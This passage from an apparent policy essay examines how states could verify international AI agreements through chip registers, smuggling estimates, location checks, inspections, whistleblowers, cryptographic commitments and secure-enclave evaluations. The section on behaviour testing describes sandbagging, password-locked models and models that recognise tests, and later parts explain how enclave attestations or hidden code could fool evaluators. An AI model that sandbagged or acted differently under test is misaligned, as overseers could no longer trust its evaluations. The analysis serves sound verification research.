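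Verification could expose a company's training methods, which could let a rival catch up without stealing any weights. Scher suggests that an AI system could read a company's code and report only whether it breaks the rules, for instance by containing a new training algorithm. Both states would then have to trust the AI reviewer, which a developer might trick. The Prover can also protect secrets by committing to a record today and opening it months later, when its contents matter less, but this gives a cheater those months as a head start.

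Without tools to check claims like these, states must rely on cruder methods. In *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, a non-expert's survey, David (in Somerville) (2026) thinks that a pause on training agreed today would probably mean shutting data centres down and using inspectors and satellites to confirm it. On that view, finer checks would let the data centres turn back on, so companies have a direct interest in those checks.

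### Why behaviour is harder to check than compute

A rule that no model may help someone build a biological weapon addresses what governments fear much more directly than a limit on chips does, but it is much harder to check. Inspectors can count chips and account for how they were used. Testers learn about a model's behaviour only from the questions they ask, and a model that gives no useful help on a thousand questions might still give it on the next.

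The failure may also be deliberate. Researchers call it sandbagging when a model does worse in a test than it could. A developer can build this in. Harack and colleagues mention the remaining problem of "password-locked" models, which seem weak until a prompt contains a secret phrase. A cryptographic commitment does not help here, because the deployed model is the same one that passed the test.

A model might also behave differently in a test even if nobody planned it. By late 2026, developers and government testers were reporting that newer frontier models more often showed signs of recognising a test. A model that recognises a test may still behave normally in it, but testers can no longer assume that it will act in use as it did in testing. A treaty that relied on test scores would have the same problem, and the Verifier would have less access to the model than its developer has.

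Some rules on a model's behaviour depend on facts outside the model. Harack and colleagues observe that a security specialist testing a company's defences and a criminal attacking them may type the same request. Enforcing a rule against helping criminals therefore requires knowing who is asking, so the Verifier again needs customer data.

Harack and colleagues therefore concentrate on rules that apply early, to chips and to the making of models. The small-scale research that Scher describes is a reason not to rely on those rules alone. Behaviour tests are probably most useful as an alarm. Scher's 28 candidate checks include testing models for unexplained gains, so that inspectors know to investigate a company if its model improves sharply and no declared work accounts for it. Sandbagging would weaken this check too, but a company that hid its model's new abilities from inspectors would also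 have to hide them from its customers.

### Designing for the worst case

Harack and colleagues made four pessimistic assumptions, so that their designs would still work if both the technology and the politics turned out badly.

If developers can train a large model across many distant data centres with little loss of efficiency, inspectors cannot check only the giant sites. Checking every small job everywhere would be very expensive, but random checks can be effective because a project split into a thousand jobs has to get all of them past the inspectors. If inspectors examine 1 percent of jobs, the chance that they pick none of the thousand is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 1 in 23,000. They would still have to recognise the job they picked as part of a larger project.

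Algorithms may also improve quickly. If, for example, the compute needed for a given ability halved every year, then after three years developers could build within the original limit a model that would once have taken eight times as much compute. Counting chip-hours would not be enough. The records have to be detailed enough for inspectors to apply new rules to them, so *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* requires that states be able to reprogram the screening without installing new hardware. Negotiators would also have to decide what to do about weaker chips, such as those in gaming computers.

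The remaining assumptions concern secrecy. If intelligence agencies and armed forces use AI for secret work, a Verifier cannot simply read the records. Harack and colleagues therefore propose a neutral data centre that both sides build, inspect and guard. An agreed test can run there on secret data without either side seeing the other's data.

Finally, they assume that a treaty may have to cover even the most sensitive uses, so military sites cannot be exempt. An army will not want a rival to know where its chips are. One answer is to put them in a shipping container that both sides inspect at a joint facility. The army then takes the container wherever it likes, while sensors and encrypted messages show that nobody has opened it. A rival might still locate the container by setting off a small earthquake and noting exactly when the container's sensors registered the shock. Harack and colleagues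 suggest countering this with shielding and less precise sensors, and call the whole idea highly speculative.

A system designed for all four assumptions at once is slower to build and more expensive. A treaty that covered only large civilian sites would need a much simpler system, and two governments in a hurry might reasonably start there. But the exempt sites would be the obvious place to cheat, so the exemption could last only while neither side feared what the other could do with the chips at those sites.

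### How certain a check has to be

No inspection system catches everything. How much it has to catch depends on what a cheater stands to win and lose. Suppose a state gains *g* if it cheats and nobody notices, and loses *L* if it is caught, both measured against keeping the agreement. If the probability of detection is *p*, cheating is worth on average

(1 − *p*) × *g* − *p* × *L*

This is negative, so cheating does not pay, when

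*p* > *g* / (*g* + *L*)

With *g* = 10 and *L* = 30, the threshold is 10/40, or 25 percent. The same formula gives about 32 percent in Gan's model of a pause, where a cheater gains 0.7 if undetected and loses 1.5 if detected. If the cheater keeps the gain after being caught, as it might with a finished model, *p* × *L* has to exceed *g*, and the threshold in the first example rises to 33 percent.

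A threshold of 25 percent sounds easy to reach, and repeated cheating makes it easier because the Verifier needs to catch a state only once. If each violation has an independent 5 percent chance of detection, the chance of detecting at least one is 26 percent after six violations and 90 percent after 45. A large training run has far more than 45 steps that the Verifier could sample.

The loss *L* is uncertain because somebody has to impose it. *How to Catch a GPU* stops at detection and leaves open what response would follow or would deter cheating. If a cheater expects its rivals to act on only half of the violations they find, the expected value of *L* falls from 30 to 15, and the threshold rises to 40 percent.

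Ambiguous evidence has the same effect. A failed check might mean cheating, a software fault or a cosmic ray that flipped a bit. According to *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working system would screen millions of workloads a day, so even one false alarm per million checks would mean several a day. If the Verifier treats each one as a violation, the agreement will soon collapse, but if it ignores them, cheating can go undetected. The draft therefore recommends learning the typical false alarms in advance and agreeing on steps of increasing disclosure that end in a finding of either error or malice. This is a reason to run long trials, like those of the seismologists, before any treaty.

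The formula also treats a state as a single decision-maker. Scher considers companies and rogue researchers too, who would weigh prison and lost investment rather than a rival's reprisals. Scher's informal guess is that criminalising such research would cut the effort going into it to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level. Criminalisation would help a great deal against private violators, but hardly at all against a secret programme ordered by a government.

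The most serious omission is the case where the gain is so large that punishment comes too late. With *g* = 1,000 and *L* = 30, detection would have to exceed 97 percent. Even that may be optimistic, because a state with a decisive lead might be beyond punishment, which would bring *L* close to zero. Detection only helps if it comes before that point. A system that eventually uncovers 60 percent of violations, but only a third of those in time, has a useful *p* of 20 percent, which is below the threshold even in the mild example. Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem, and how often they must inspect depends partly on "breakout time", the time a state would need to build a weapon. There is no agreed breakout time for AI, and better algorithms would keep shortening it.

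When the stakes are this high, threats of punishment are a weak deterrent, and states would do better to reduce what a state could gain by cheating. Accounting for nearly all chips does this, because a secret programme limited to the remaining chips would advance slowly, giving the other side more time to find it.

### Several checks at once

Since no single method is reliable enough, most designs combine several. Shih and colleagues discuss three complementary approaches: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. Judging by their names, these seem to differ in whether the Verifier relies on people with access, mathematical evidence or physical equipment, respectively. An outside audit is a clear case of oversight. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines it as rigorous third-party verification of developers' safety and security claims, based on deep and secure access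 to non-public information.

Baker and colleagues at RAND divide the field into six layers. The table gives the main strength and weakness that they find in each.

| Layer | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Clearest view of what the chips do | States may not trust the suppliers, and may have to replace insecure chips |
| Network taps, which copy or fingerprint the traffic in a cable | Engineers can add them to existing chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware next to the chips |
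| Sensors, such as power meters | Engineers can add them to existing chips | The analysis probably needs separate trusted computers |
| Whistleblower programmes | Simple and nearly ready | Depend on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Simple, with precedents | Accomplices may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | May work without the other side's consent | Hard for third parties to confirm |

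The two schemes overlap only loosely. Whistleblowers and interviews fit under oversight, and taps and sensors under infrastructure. Chip security features combine equipment with cryptographic proof, while intelligence work fits none of the three approaches well, since it needs no cooperation. An approach is a kind of evidence, whereas Baker and colleagues intend each layer, once complete, to be able to verify compliance by itself, including the absence of hidden data centres. Proof alone could not do that, because even a flawless proof about declared work cannot rule out an undeclared site.

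Baker and colleagues call the layers "largely independent", and the chance of catching a violation depends heavily on how independent they are. Suppose each of the six layers has a 30 percent chance of catching a violation. If they fail independently, the chance that all six miss it is 0.7 to the power of 6, or 12 percent, so together they have an 88 percent chance of catching it. If whatever defeats one technical layer defeats all three, and the three layers that depend on people also fail together, the six work like two and the chance falls to 51 percent. If a single weakness defeats everything, the chance is 30 percent, the same as for one layer. For a state with 60 to gain and 30 to lose, the deterrence threshold is 67 percent, so the layers would deter it only in the first of these three cases.

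There are good reasons to expect several layers to fail together. A government that keeps its secret project small and staffs it with loyal people weakens whistleblowing, interviews and intelligence from human sources at once. Taps and sensors may send their data to the same trusted computers for analysis. An attacker can also build a replica of the whole system, practise on it in private and use only methods that beat every layer together. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* acknowledges this danger but argues that getting past all the layers on every attempt would still be hard.

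Designers can make the layers harder to defeat together by giving them less in common. Harack and colleagues suggest running two technical systems in parallel, one using security features in the chips and the other using equipment on the network. Each would have its own root of trust, the component or key that everyone must trust in order to trust the system's reports. Using different suppliers and separate computers for the analysis would help for the same reason. Red teams would also have to attack the layers together, because testing one device at a time would miss a weakness they share.

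## What can be checked with little new technology

Several of these checks need political permission more than new inventions. Governments already know how to compare sales records, photograph buildings, count objects in a room and question staff. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) sorts ten methods by whose consent each requires. A state can use satellites, whistleblowers, electricity data, customs records and financial intelligence on its own. It needs the other side's agreement to inspect data centres, chip factories and AI developers. Automatic reports of a chip's location or use depend on rules about how chips are designed.

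### Counting chips

Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips from the factory rather than searching for secret data centres, because only a few companies make the chips and a hidden building may be hard to find. Inspectors would use declarations or factory records to establish how many chips exist at one moment, then make sure none disappear.

Even outsiders can estimate production. Epoch AI, a research group, calculates that Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs, Google's AI chips, in the third quarter of 2026. That was about 65 percent more chips than in the previous quarter but twice the total computing power, because the newer chips are more powerful. A register therefore has to record each chip's type. Analysts usually count in H100-equivalents, which ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* defines as a chip's peak operations per second at low precision, divided by the H100's.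 The unit ignores memory and networking, which also affect how useful a chip is for training.

The ledger below is for an imaginary state, with invented figures.

| Entry | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Made or imported | 5,000,000 |
| Declared, and counted by inspectors | −4,300,000 |
| Exported, matching the buyers' records | −450,000 |
| Scrapped, with the remains shown to inspectors | −150,000 |
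| **Unexplained** | **100,000** |

The unexplained chips may be lost, broken or badly recorded. The cautious assumption is that they all work together in a secret project. Suppose also that an H100 can perform 10^15 operations per second at the precision used for training, that the project achieves 40 percent of this in practice, and that it runs for 180 days, or about 1.56 × 10^7 seconds. The project could then perform

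100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 1.56 × 10^7 ≈ 6.2 × 10^26 operations

Wasil and colleagues put the largest training runs of 2024 at about 10^25 operations. The largest runs have grown since then, but a 2 percent gap in the ledger would still leave room for a run about 60 times the 2024 figure. On the same assumptions, 1,600 unexplained chips could reach 10^25 operations in six months. To rule that out, the ledger would have to balance to within 0.03 percent, and it is hard to imagine records that accurate.

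The 100,000 missing chips amount to 2.3 percent of those the inspectors have counted, so a secret project using them would have far less compute than the state uses openly. Chip accounting can therefore show that a rival isn't secretly developing AI at full scale, though it cannot rule out a smaller project.

The entries will also contain errors. In April 2026, Epoch AI corrected its worldwide total, which had been too high by about 1 million H100-equivalents, or around 5 percent, because it had not properly subtracted Oracle's chips. Official records should be better than a public estimate, but chips that pass between owners are easy to count twice. If the first entry in the ledger is wrong by 2 percent in either direction, the true remainder could be anything from zero to 200,000. The same percentage error also covers more chips each year. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of chips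 sold per quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year. If the total stock grew as fast, a 2 percent gap would be 250,000 chips after one year.

Governments could start keeping such records now by requiring chip makers to log each chip's serial number and first buyer, and owners to log every resale, failure and disposal. A government that does not want to show its register yet could deposit a cryptographic commitment to it every quarter, which would later prove that nobody had rewritten the old entries. Starting early matters because investigators may never be able to trace chips sold before the records begin.

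### How well anyone can trace chips today

Since 2022, the US Commerce Department has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. Attempts to measure the smuggling that followed give some idea of how far outsiders can trace chips after the first sale. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) draws on indictments and press investigations, which point to nearly 300,000 diverted or missing H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Much smuggling goes undetected, so Epoch AI puts the true figure between 290,000 and 1.6 million, with 90 percent confidence. Its median estimate of 660,000 would be roughly a third of China's total compute.

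The documented smuggled chips alone equal about a quarter of the chips China bought legally or made itself, which implies a legal and domestic supply of around 1.2 million. The gap between the low and high estimates of smuggling is larger than that entire supply.

Other methods also suggest a large trade. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* compares the two countries' customs records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Customs offices often disagree for innocent reasons, such as classifying goods differently, but a sixfold difference is hard to explain that way. Anyone can repeat this comparison without asking either government. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), a study for the research organisation C4ADS, combined trade data with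 Chinese government and company records and found routes through university purchases and South-East Asian intermediaries. *No Red Flags*, by the semiconductor analysts Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), counts more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips that ended up in China. That is enough power for about 1.1 million H100s, if each needs about 1.4 kilowatts including its share of the servers and cooling.

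CNAS (2025), an American think tank, added up the stock that sellers claimed in Chinese online listings in December 2024 and found about 100,000 H100s. Its researchers called the data patchy and probably unreliable, but the evidence of smuggling has since improved. In early December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged to the Senate that smugglers are taking computers with Nvidia chips into China, and the dispute is now mainly about how many.

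Some of the compute that Chinese companies use never enters China. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that smuggled chips and chips rented remotely probably make up almost half of China's AI compute. A register of chip locations would not reveal remote rentals, because a rented chip in Malaysia is where its owner says it is. The register also needs to record who uses each chip.

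Under a treaty, China would have to declare chips smuggled in violation of American law, and an honest declaration could expose its buyers to punishment. To get a complete count, the United States would probably have to promise not to use the declarations in smuggling cases. Otherwise several hundred thousand chips might stay hidden for reasons unrelated to the treaty, and nobody could distinguish them from chips hidden for a secret training project.

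### The American rules on chip location

The United States is close to requiring companies to track exported chips. On 8 December 2026, a senior House Republican released the text of the annual defence bill, which includes such a requirement, but the House had not yet voted on it (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*). The measure began in May 2025 as the Chip Security Act, and lawmakers have changed it several times since.

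A version that Representative Huizenga proposed in June (*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026) would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for every AI data-centre chip sent abroad. The mechanism could be a periodic audit at the customer's site, a regular statement from a trusted company that all its chips are accounted for, or a "ping" that checks the chip's location. The department could also approve other methods and require different ones for different regions and companies.

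In a ping check, a server in a known place sends a message and the chip returns a signed reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes at most 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. A reply that fast to a server in Kuala Lumpur would show that the chip is not in mainland China. A smuggler can delay the reply to make the chip seem further away, but cannot make it seem closer without the secret key that signs the reply. Scher and Thiergart explain that anyone who extracts this key can fake the chip's location by having another computer near the server answer in its place.

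The industry disagrees about whether this would work. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately said they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm his account. There is better evidence in what Nvidia did later. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company announced it would require specialised cloud companies outside the United States to install software that can track its processors for government audits. That shows tracking is practical when the customer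 cooperates, which a smuggler won't do.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law argues that location checks would be unreliable at scale and could open new security holes. It compares them to the Clipper chip, a 1990s encryption chip that gave the US government a way to decrypt communications. A researcher soon found a serious flaw in it. The comparison is weaker for audits and company statements, which add nothing to the chip. Huizenga's text also does not direct the department to require kill switches or physical changes to hardware. But the objection to pings is reasonable, because any software with access to a chip's secret key could be attacked.

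The most useful part of the proposal for a treaty may be the provision that lets the Commerce Department keep a record of every exported chip, with its location and current user. The record is optional, but *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a post by a self-described non-expert, argues that it should be compulsory because it could later help verify a treaty. That seems right. However, Huizenga's text exempts chips inside the United States, and China would hardly accept a register that covered its own data centres but not American ones. Beijing has already denounced the three chip measures in the defence bill, including this proposal (Chow, July 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The records and software could carry over to a treaty, but the two states would need a new legal basis that bound both equally.

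### Declared sites, satellites and electricity

The state would declare its data centres, listing each site's location, owner, power supply, and number and type of chips. If the Verifier finds even one large site missing from the list, it has found a clear violation without needing to know what the machines were doing.

Wasil and colleagues note that commercial satellites can detect objects less than a metre across, including specialised cooling units, and that infrared images can reveal heat from a building whose purpose is unclear. Electricity data provide another estimate. At 1.4 kilowatts per H100, the 100,000 unexplained chips in the ledger would draw 140 megawatts if they were all at one site, which would be difficult to hide from anyone monitoring the grid.

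A careful cheater would spread 100,000 chips across many sites. Scher and Thiergart warn that sites with as few as 5,000 chips each might be able to train a large model together. At that size, the chips would fill 20 sites, each drawing 7 megawatts, about as much as a factory might. Wasil and colleagues add that a state could hide a data centre by building it underground, pumping its heat into a lake or putting it inside a power plant, where neither its heat nor its electricity use would stand out. They think rough energy measurements may detect only large violations.

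States can improve this evidence before any treaty. Each could map the other's known data centres now, so that analysts can recognise later changes. Each could also compare the electricity a region uses with what its declared industries should need, much as economists have done to question China's growth figures. Investigators can use customs and banking records to find suspicious buyers, although shell companies can disguise a purchase and customs records don't cover chips a state makes for itself. An agreement could then add a promise not to interfere with satellites, as American and Russian nuclear treaties did.

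### Inspections and separate sites

Inspectors can settle many of the questions that satellite observations raise. According to Scher and Thiergart, states could begin physical inspections immediately if the host let inspectors in. The inspectors would count the chips and install cameras to ensure that none left the building unnoticed. They would also have to log repairs, because a technician could remove a working chip under the pretense that it was faulty and send it to a secret site.

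Inspectors don't need to check every chip. If a site declares 100,000 chips but has secretly moved 1,000 of them elsewhere, inspectors who ask to see 300 chips, chosen at random by serial number, have a 95 percent chance (1 − 0.99^300) of finding at least one missing. If the site has moved only 100 chips, the chance falls to 26 percent. Sampling can therefore catch large diversions from declared sites with little effort, and repeated visits raise the chance of catching small ones.

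Inspectors have to visit with little warning. Rehman criticises the Chip Security Act for requiring only "periodic" audits, because an owner who knows the date can move things beforehand. Nuclear inspectors combine scheduled visits with unannounced ones for this reason. But a host with secrets in the building will want time to cover them up, and inspectors cannot tell whether it is using that time to hide a violation.

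A state can avoid much of this conflict by building AI facilities apart from unrelated military secrets. For example, a data centre might have 50,000 chips that serve commercial customers and 2,000 that serve an intelligence agency, and stand next to a laboratory that designs missiles. A treaty inspector would need to see all 52,000 chips and would pass the laboratory on the way. The government could refuse the visit, which would add all 52,000 chips to the unexplained remainder, or allow it and risk revealing something about its missiles, which the treaty does not cover. If the laboratory were elsewhere, and the agency's computers were in their own building with a separate entrance, power supply and staff list, inspectors could visit the commercial site at a few hours' notice.

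The agency's chips would still count towards the treaty, and inspecting them would still be delicate. Putting secret AI work in its own building also shows a rival where to spy or aim weapons, so some governments may prefer to hide such work among commercial customers. They could at least keep AI chips away from weapons laboratories, command centres and other places that have nothing to do with AI. This is cheap to arrange while a data centre is being planned, but expensive once it is running. Moving secret equipment in the weeks after a treaty is signed would also look like cheating, even if it were innocent. Governments can make this choice through their building permits and military contracts, without waiting for a rival to do the same.

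### People who know

Counting chips reveals little about what they are used for, but the people who run them often know. Wasil and colleagues suggest rewarding verified information and offering those who report it anonymous channels and legal protection, including across borders. They cite an American programme that pays people who report financial crimes 10 to 30 percent of the resulting penalties. In 2016, three whistleblowers revealed that the bank Merrill Lynch had misused up to $58 billion of customers' money a day. The bank paid $415 million, and the whistleblowers received $83 million.

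That programme works inside a country whose government wants to know about the crime, but in a secret state project the government is the offender, and an engineer who reports it may face prison for treason. Regular interviews help because a private conversation with inspectors doesn't mark anyone as a traitor if everyone has one. The inspectors could also ask people in different jobs about the same machines and look for contradictions.

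Someone is more likely to report a large secret project than a small one. If each participant has a 1 percent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 87 percent with 200 participants but only 18 percent with 20. Hand-picked staff would lower both figures. If AI systems take over more of the work, a secret project will need fewer people, and a report will become less likely.

Governments could now pass laws to protect whistleblowers and open channels for their reports, and companies could keep lists of who works on large training runs so that inspectors would later know whom to interview. The two states would also need to agree on immunity for anyone who speaks honestly to a foreign inspector, because the interviews would reveal little without it.

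### More access, or switching the machines off

Scher and Thiergart's argument that access can often replace missing technology is convincing for counting and locating chips. A Verifier could use a ping from a secure chip to learn roughly where it is without anyone entering the building, but an inspector with a list of serial numbers and a few cameras can do the same today. The host has to accept that the inspector learns more than the ping would reveal.

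Access is a poorer substitute when inspectors need to know what the chips are computing, because the host would then also have to show its code and data, which it most wants to protect. To avoid this, Scher and Thiergart suggest a physical restriction that lets groups of, for example, 128 chips communicate quickly with each other but gives each group only a slow connection to the outside. That connection could carry the text of users' questions and answers but not the far larger flow of data that training across many groups requires. Inspectors would need to check the cables, which they could do without seeing the code.

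If even that is unavailable, the states can shut data centres down. As David's survey notes, a pause on training agreed today would probably require this. A shutdown is much easier to verify than a restriction on use. Inspectors can seal the racks without looking at any code. A site that normally draws 140 megawatts and now draws two is not training a large model, and satellites and power meters can confirm that between visits.

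If renting an H100 costs $2 an hour, a pause that idles 100,000 of them would cost their owners about $1.75 billion a year in lost income, and one that idles the 4.3 million declared chips in the ledger would cost about $75 billion. These figures exclude losses to the businesses and public services that depend on the chips. Companies would also press their governments to end the pause, so it might not last long. The state with more chips would lose more money under the same rule and might demand something in return.

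The two states could lose less by shutting down only some sites, or by allowing inference where inspectors have limited the connections. With either exception, they would again have to check how the running chips are used.

A shutdown also leaves the chips intact, so a government that expelled the inspectors might have its data centres running again within days. Inspectors could gain more warning by removing the cables between racks and storing them in a third country, which would make restarting slower. But they would then need to know in some detail how the racks in each data centre are connected, which its owner might want to keep secret.

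Scher and Thiergart's argument depends heavily on the assumption that leaders are firmly committed to an agreement. Governments that wanted only a modest limit on training would probably refuse to let foreign inspectors into their data centres or to lose tens of billions of dollars a year.

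## Proving what a computer did without showing the data

Cryptographers and chip designers have found several ways to check what a computer did without making its owner show the code and data. A cryptographic commitment fixes the contents of a secret file so that its owner cannot change them later. Confidential computing runs agreed code on secret data inside a protected part of a computer. A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that a result is correct. These methods differ greatly in the resources they need and in whom the two states would have to trust.

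### Fixing a file in advance

A commitment usually relies on a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string. SHA-256, a common one, always produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The string for a file containing only "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while the string for "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the file from the string or to find two files that produce the same string. The best general method for finding such a pair takes about 2^128 attempts, far more than all the world's computers could make.

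Suppose the Prover finishes training a model in January, hashes the file of weights and gives the resulting string to the Verifier. In June the two sides disagree about which model the Prover had in January. The Prover loads the weights onto a machine that both sides trust, and the machine hashes them again. If the strings match, this is the January file, because changing even one weight would have produced a different string.

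Short or predictable files need extra protection. If the file contained only the number of chips at a site, the Verifier could hash every number up to ten million on a laptop and see which one matched. The Prover therefore adds a long random number *r* and hands over

commitment = hash(*r*, file)

It keeps *r* secret until it opens the file. With 256 random bits in *r*, guessing becomes hopeless.

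The Prover could still commit to a false chip count, or commit to ten different counts and later open whichever suited it. An agreement would therefore have to allow exactly one commitment per site and period, and inspectors would have to check the contents against other evidence, such as their own count. For records of what chips computed, Harack proposes hardware that generates the commitments during the computation, in a way the Verifier finds credible, so that the owner could not write a more favorable record afterwards.

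A state would need to commit to millions of files, and a Merkle tree lets it do so with one string. The table shows how to build a tree for four files.

| Level | Contents |
|---|---|
| Files | A, B, C, D |
| Hashes of the files | *a*, *b*, *c*, *d* |
| Hashes of pairs | *ab* = hash(*a*, *b*), *cd* = hash(*c*, *d*) |
| Root | hash(*ab*, *cd*) |

The Prover gives the Verifier only the root. To reveal file C later, the Prover sends C with the strings *d* and *ab*. The Verifier hashes C to get *c*, combines *c* with *d* to get *cd*, combines *ab* with *cd*, and compares the result with the root. If each file includes its own random number, the Verifier learns nothing about A, B or D.

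Doubling the number of files adds only one string to each proof. In a register of 4.3 million chips, the Prover could open a single entry with 23 strings, or 736 bytes. An inspector who found a chip in an unlisted building could ask the owner to open that chip's entry in last quarter's register. If the owner had left the chip out, there would be no entry to open. The same kind of tree can hold the snapshots of a training run.

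### Running secret tests on a secret model

Somebody still has to examine the file when the Prover opens it. If the file is an AI model, both the weights and the Verifier's test questions may have to stay secret. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that existing arrangements protect the evaluator's secrets especially poorly.

Confidential computing addresses this with a protected area called a secure enclave. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains how two parties who do not trust each other can use one. The main steps are as follows.

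1. In the factory, the chip's maker burns unique secret numbers into it. The chip derives a private signing key from them, and the maker publishes a certificate vouching for the matching public key.
2. When the enclave starts, the system hashes each layer of software before running it, from the firmware up to the test program. Engineers call these hashes measurements. The chip also creates a temporary key, which it uses to encrypt everything the enclave keeps in memory.
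3. The Verifier sends a fresh random number. The chip returns an attestation, a signed report that contains the measurements, the random number and a new public key belonging to this enclave.
4. The Verifier checks the signature against the maker's certificate and compares the measurements with the ones it expects. The random number rules out an old report that somebody has replayed.
5. The Verifier sends its secret tests through an encrypted channel tied to the enclave's new key. The Prover makes the same checks and sends in the model weights.
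6. The enclave runs the tests, releases the agreed result, such as a score, and shuts down.

A measurement is useful only if the Verifier knows which software it represents. The developers therefore publish the source code and ensure that anyone who compiles it gets exactly the same file, and so the same hash. The Verifier can compile the code itself or ask someone it trusts to do so.

The software also has to be secure. An enclave that allowed remote logins would still produce a valid attestation, and an administrator could then log in and change the code. Reading the source before approving it would reveal this kind of flaw, but sometimes the code is secret as well, because a company may want to hide how it runs its model or an evaluator may want to hide how it grades the answers.

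Trask and colleagues suggest that each side hide only parts of its program, and that software in the enclave confirm that the hidden parts call only functions on an approved list. The list would include basic mathematical operations, such as adding two arrays of numbers, and exclude anything that can send data out. The evaluator would know that the hidden code could not send the questions out directly, but not exactly what it computed. This is weaker than seeing the code, because a hidden program made entirely of approved operations could still change the model's answers when it detected a test. The Verifier would therefore also need evidence that the same program serves ordinary users.

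### What the demonstrations tested

The first trial of this approach between an AI company and a government body took place in 2024. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes how OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, worked with Anthropic and what is now the UK AI Security Institute. GPT-2, an old model that anyone can download, stood in for a secret model owned by Anthropic, and five rows from CAMEL-bio, a public set of biology questions, stood in for a secret test owned by the institute.

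Each organisation put its asset on its own server, along with a mock version of the same form. A researcher used the mock versions to write a program that would run the questions through the model. The program would run in an enclave in Microsoft's cloud, on an AMD processor and one Nvidia H100. Both organisations reviewed the program and the rules for its use, checked the enclave's attestation through services run by Microsoft and Nvidia, and approved the run. Their servers then sent the model and the questions to the enclave over encrypted channels. The enclave ran the model, sent the answers to the researcher who had proposed the test, and shut down.

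The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on the same call. Transferring the files, running the test and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds, and people spent the rest, about 96 percent of the time, agreeing on what to run. The researcher got the output without needing the other side's files, but could see the model's whole architecture, which a company would normally want to hide.

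Both assets were public, so Harack is wrong to describe this as a test on private data. Harack also writes that the approach could be applied at scale today, which goes further than the trial did. The team used one GPU and listed larger clusters as future work, partly because the timing of messages between chips might reveal something about the model. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* later acknowledged that the 2024 trial had not achieved the central goal of protecting two organisations' actual secrets. Nobody in the trial tried to steal the files, so it showed that the procedure worked between cooperative partners but gave little evidence about its security.

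In August 2026, Isaac, Messing and Lum announced in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that Google DeepMind had let outsiders test a proprietary model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, in this way, with real secrets on both sides. AVERI, an American institute for AI auditing, supplied unreleased questions from the industry consortium MLCommons. No model had ever processed these questions, which covered subjects such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own questions about harmful content in Singapore. The evaluators did not see the weights, and Google did not see the questions or the answers. AVERI's staff decrypted and graded the answers to the MLCommons questions.

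The 2026 trial was a considerable advance, but it depended heavily on trust in Google. According to Trask and colleagues, removing Google's proprietary components from the program would have taken too much engineering, so AVERI agreed to run some code that it could not inspect. Outsiders also could not reproduce the operating system builds. Google's services signed and verified the attestation report, and Google owned the cloud. In a treaty, the Prover would own the building, write code that the Verifier could not read and help to certify that everything was in order. A rival state could not reasonably accept those terms, although AVERI could accept them from a company that had invited it in.

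The trial also used a single H100, whereas the largest models need many chips working together. Speed may be a smaller problem, since Nvidia puts the slowdown from these protections at under 5 percent. Trask and colleagues now consider legal agreements and code review the main bottleneck. NIST, the American standards agency, is working with OpenMined on further evaluations of this kind, which may help make those procedures routine.

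### Who stands behind the signature

An attestation is a chain of signatures. The Verifier trusts the report because the chip signed it with its key, and trusts the key because the chip's maker issued a certificate for it. No one certifies the maker, so the maker is the root of trust. The system in the 2026 trial relied on Intel for the main processor and Nvidia for the AI chip.

Trask and colleagues openly state their assumption that defeating an enclave would require the cloud provider and the chip's maker to collude, which customers can usually assume these companies have too little reason to do. This is sensible for a hospital renting computers, but much less so when the United States is the Prover and China is the Verifier, because the maker would be an American company. The US government could order it to certify a key that does not belong to a genuine chip. Whoever held that key could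 sign a report stating that a data centre was running permitted code, whatever it was really running. The Americans could also read the secret tests that China sent to what it believed was an enclave.

As the Prover, China would instead worry about putting its secrets inside a chip that an American company designed, perhaps with a hidden way to extract them. Using a Chinese chip would give the United States the same worries.

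The lowest layers of software make this harder to resolve, because Intel and AMD keep them secret and nobody else can rebuild them. Trask and colleagues argue that these layers are the same for every customer, so a data centre operator cannot alter them to attack one victim. That helps against a dishonest cloud company, but not against a government that knows of a flaw in every copy and is waiting to use it on one important target.

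The two states could run each check on both an American and a Chinese chip and accept the result only if the two agreed. A false result would then be accepted only if both makers cheated, or if one chip fooled the other side's Verifier in exactly the same way. But the secret data would be on both chips, and either could leak it.

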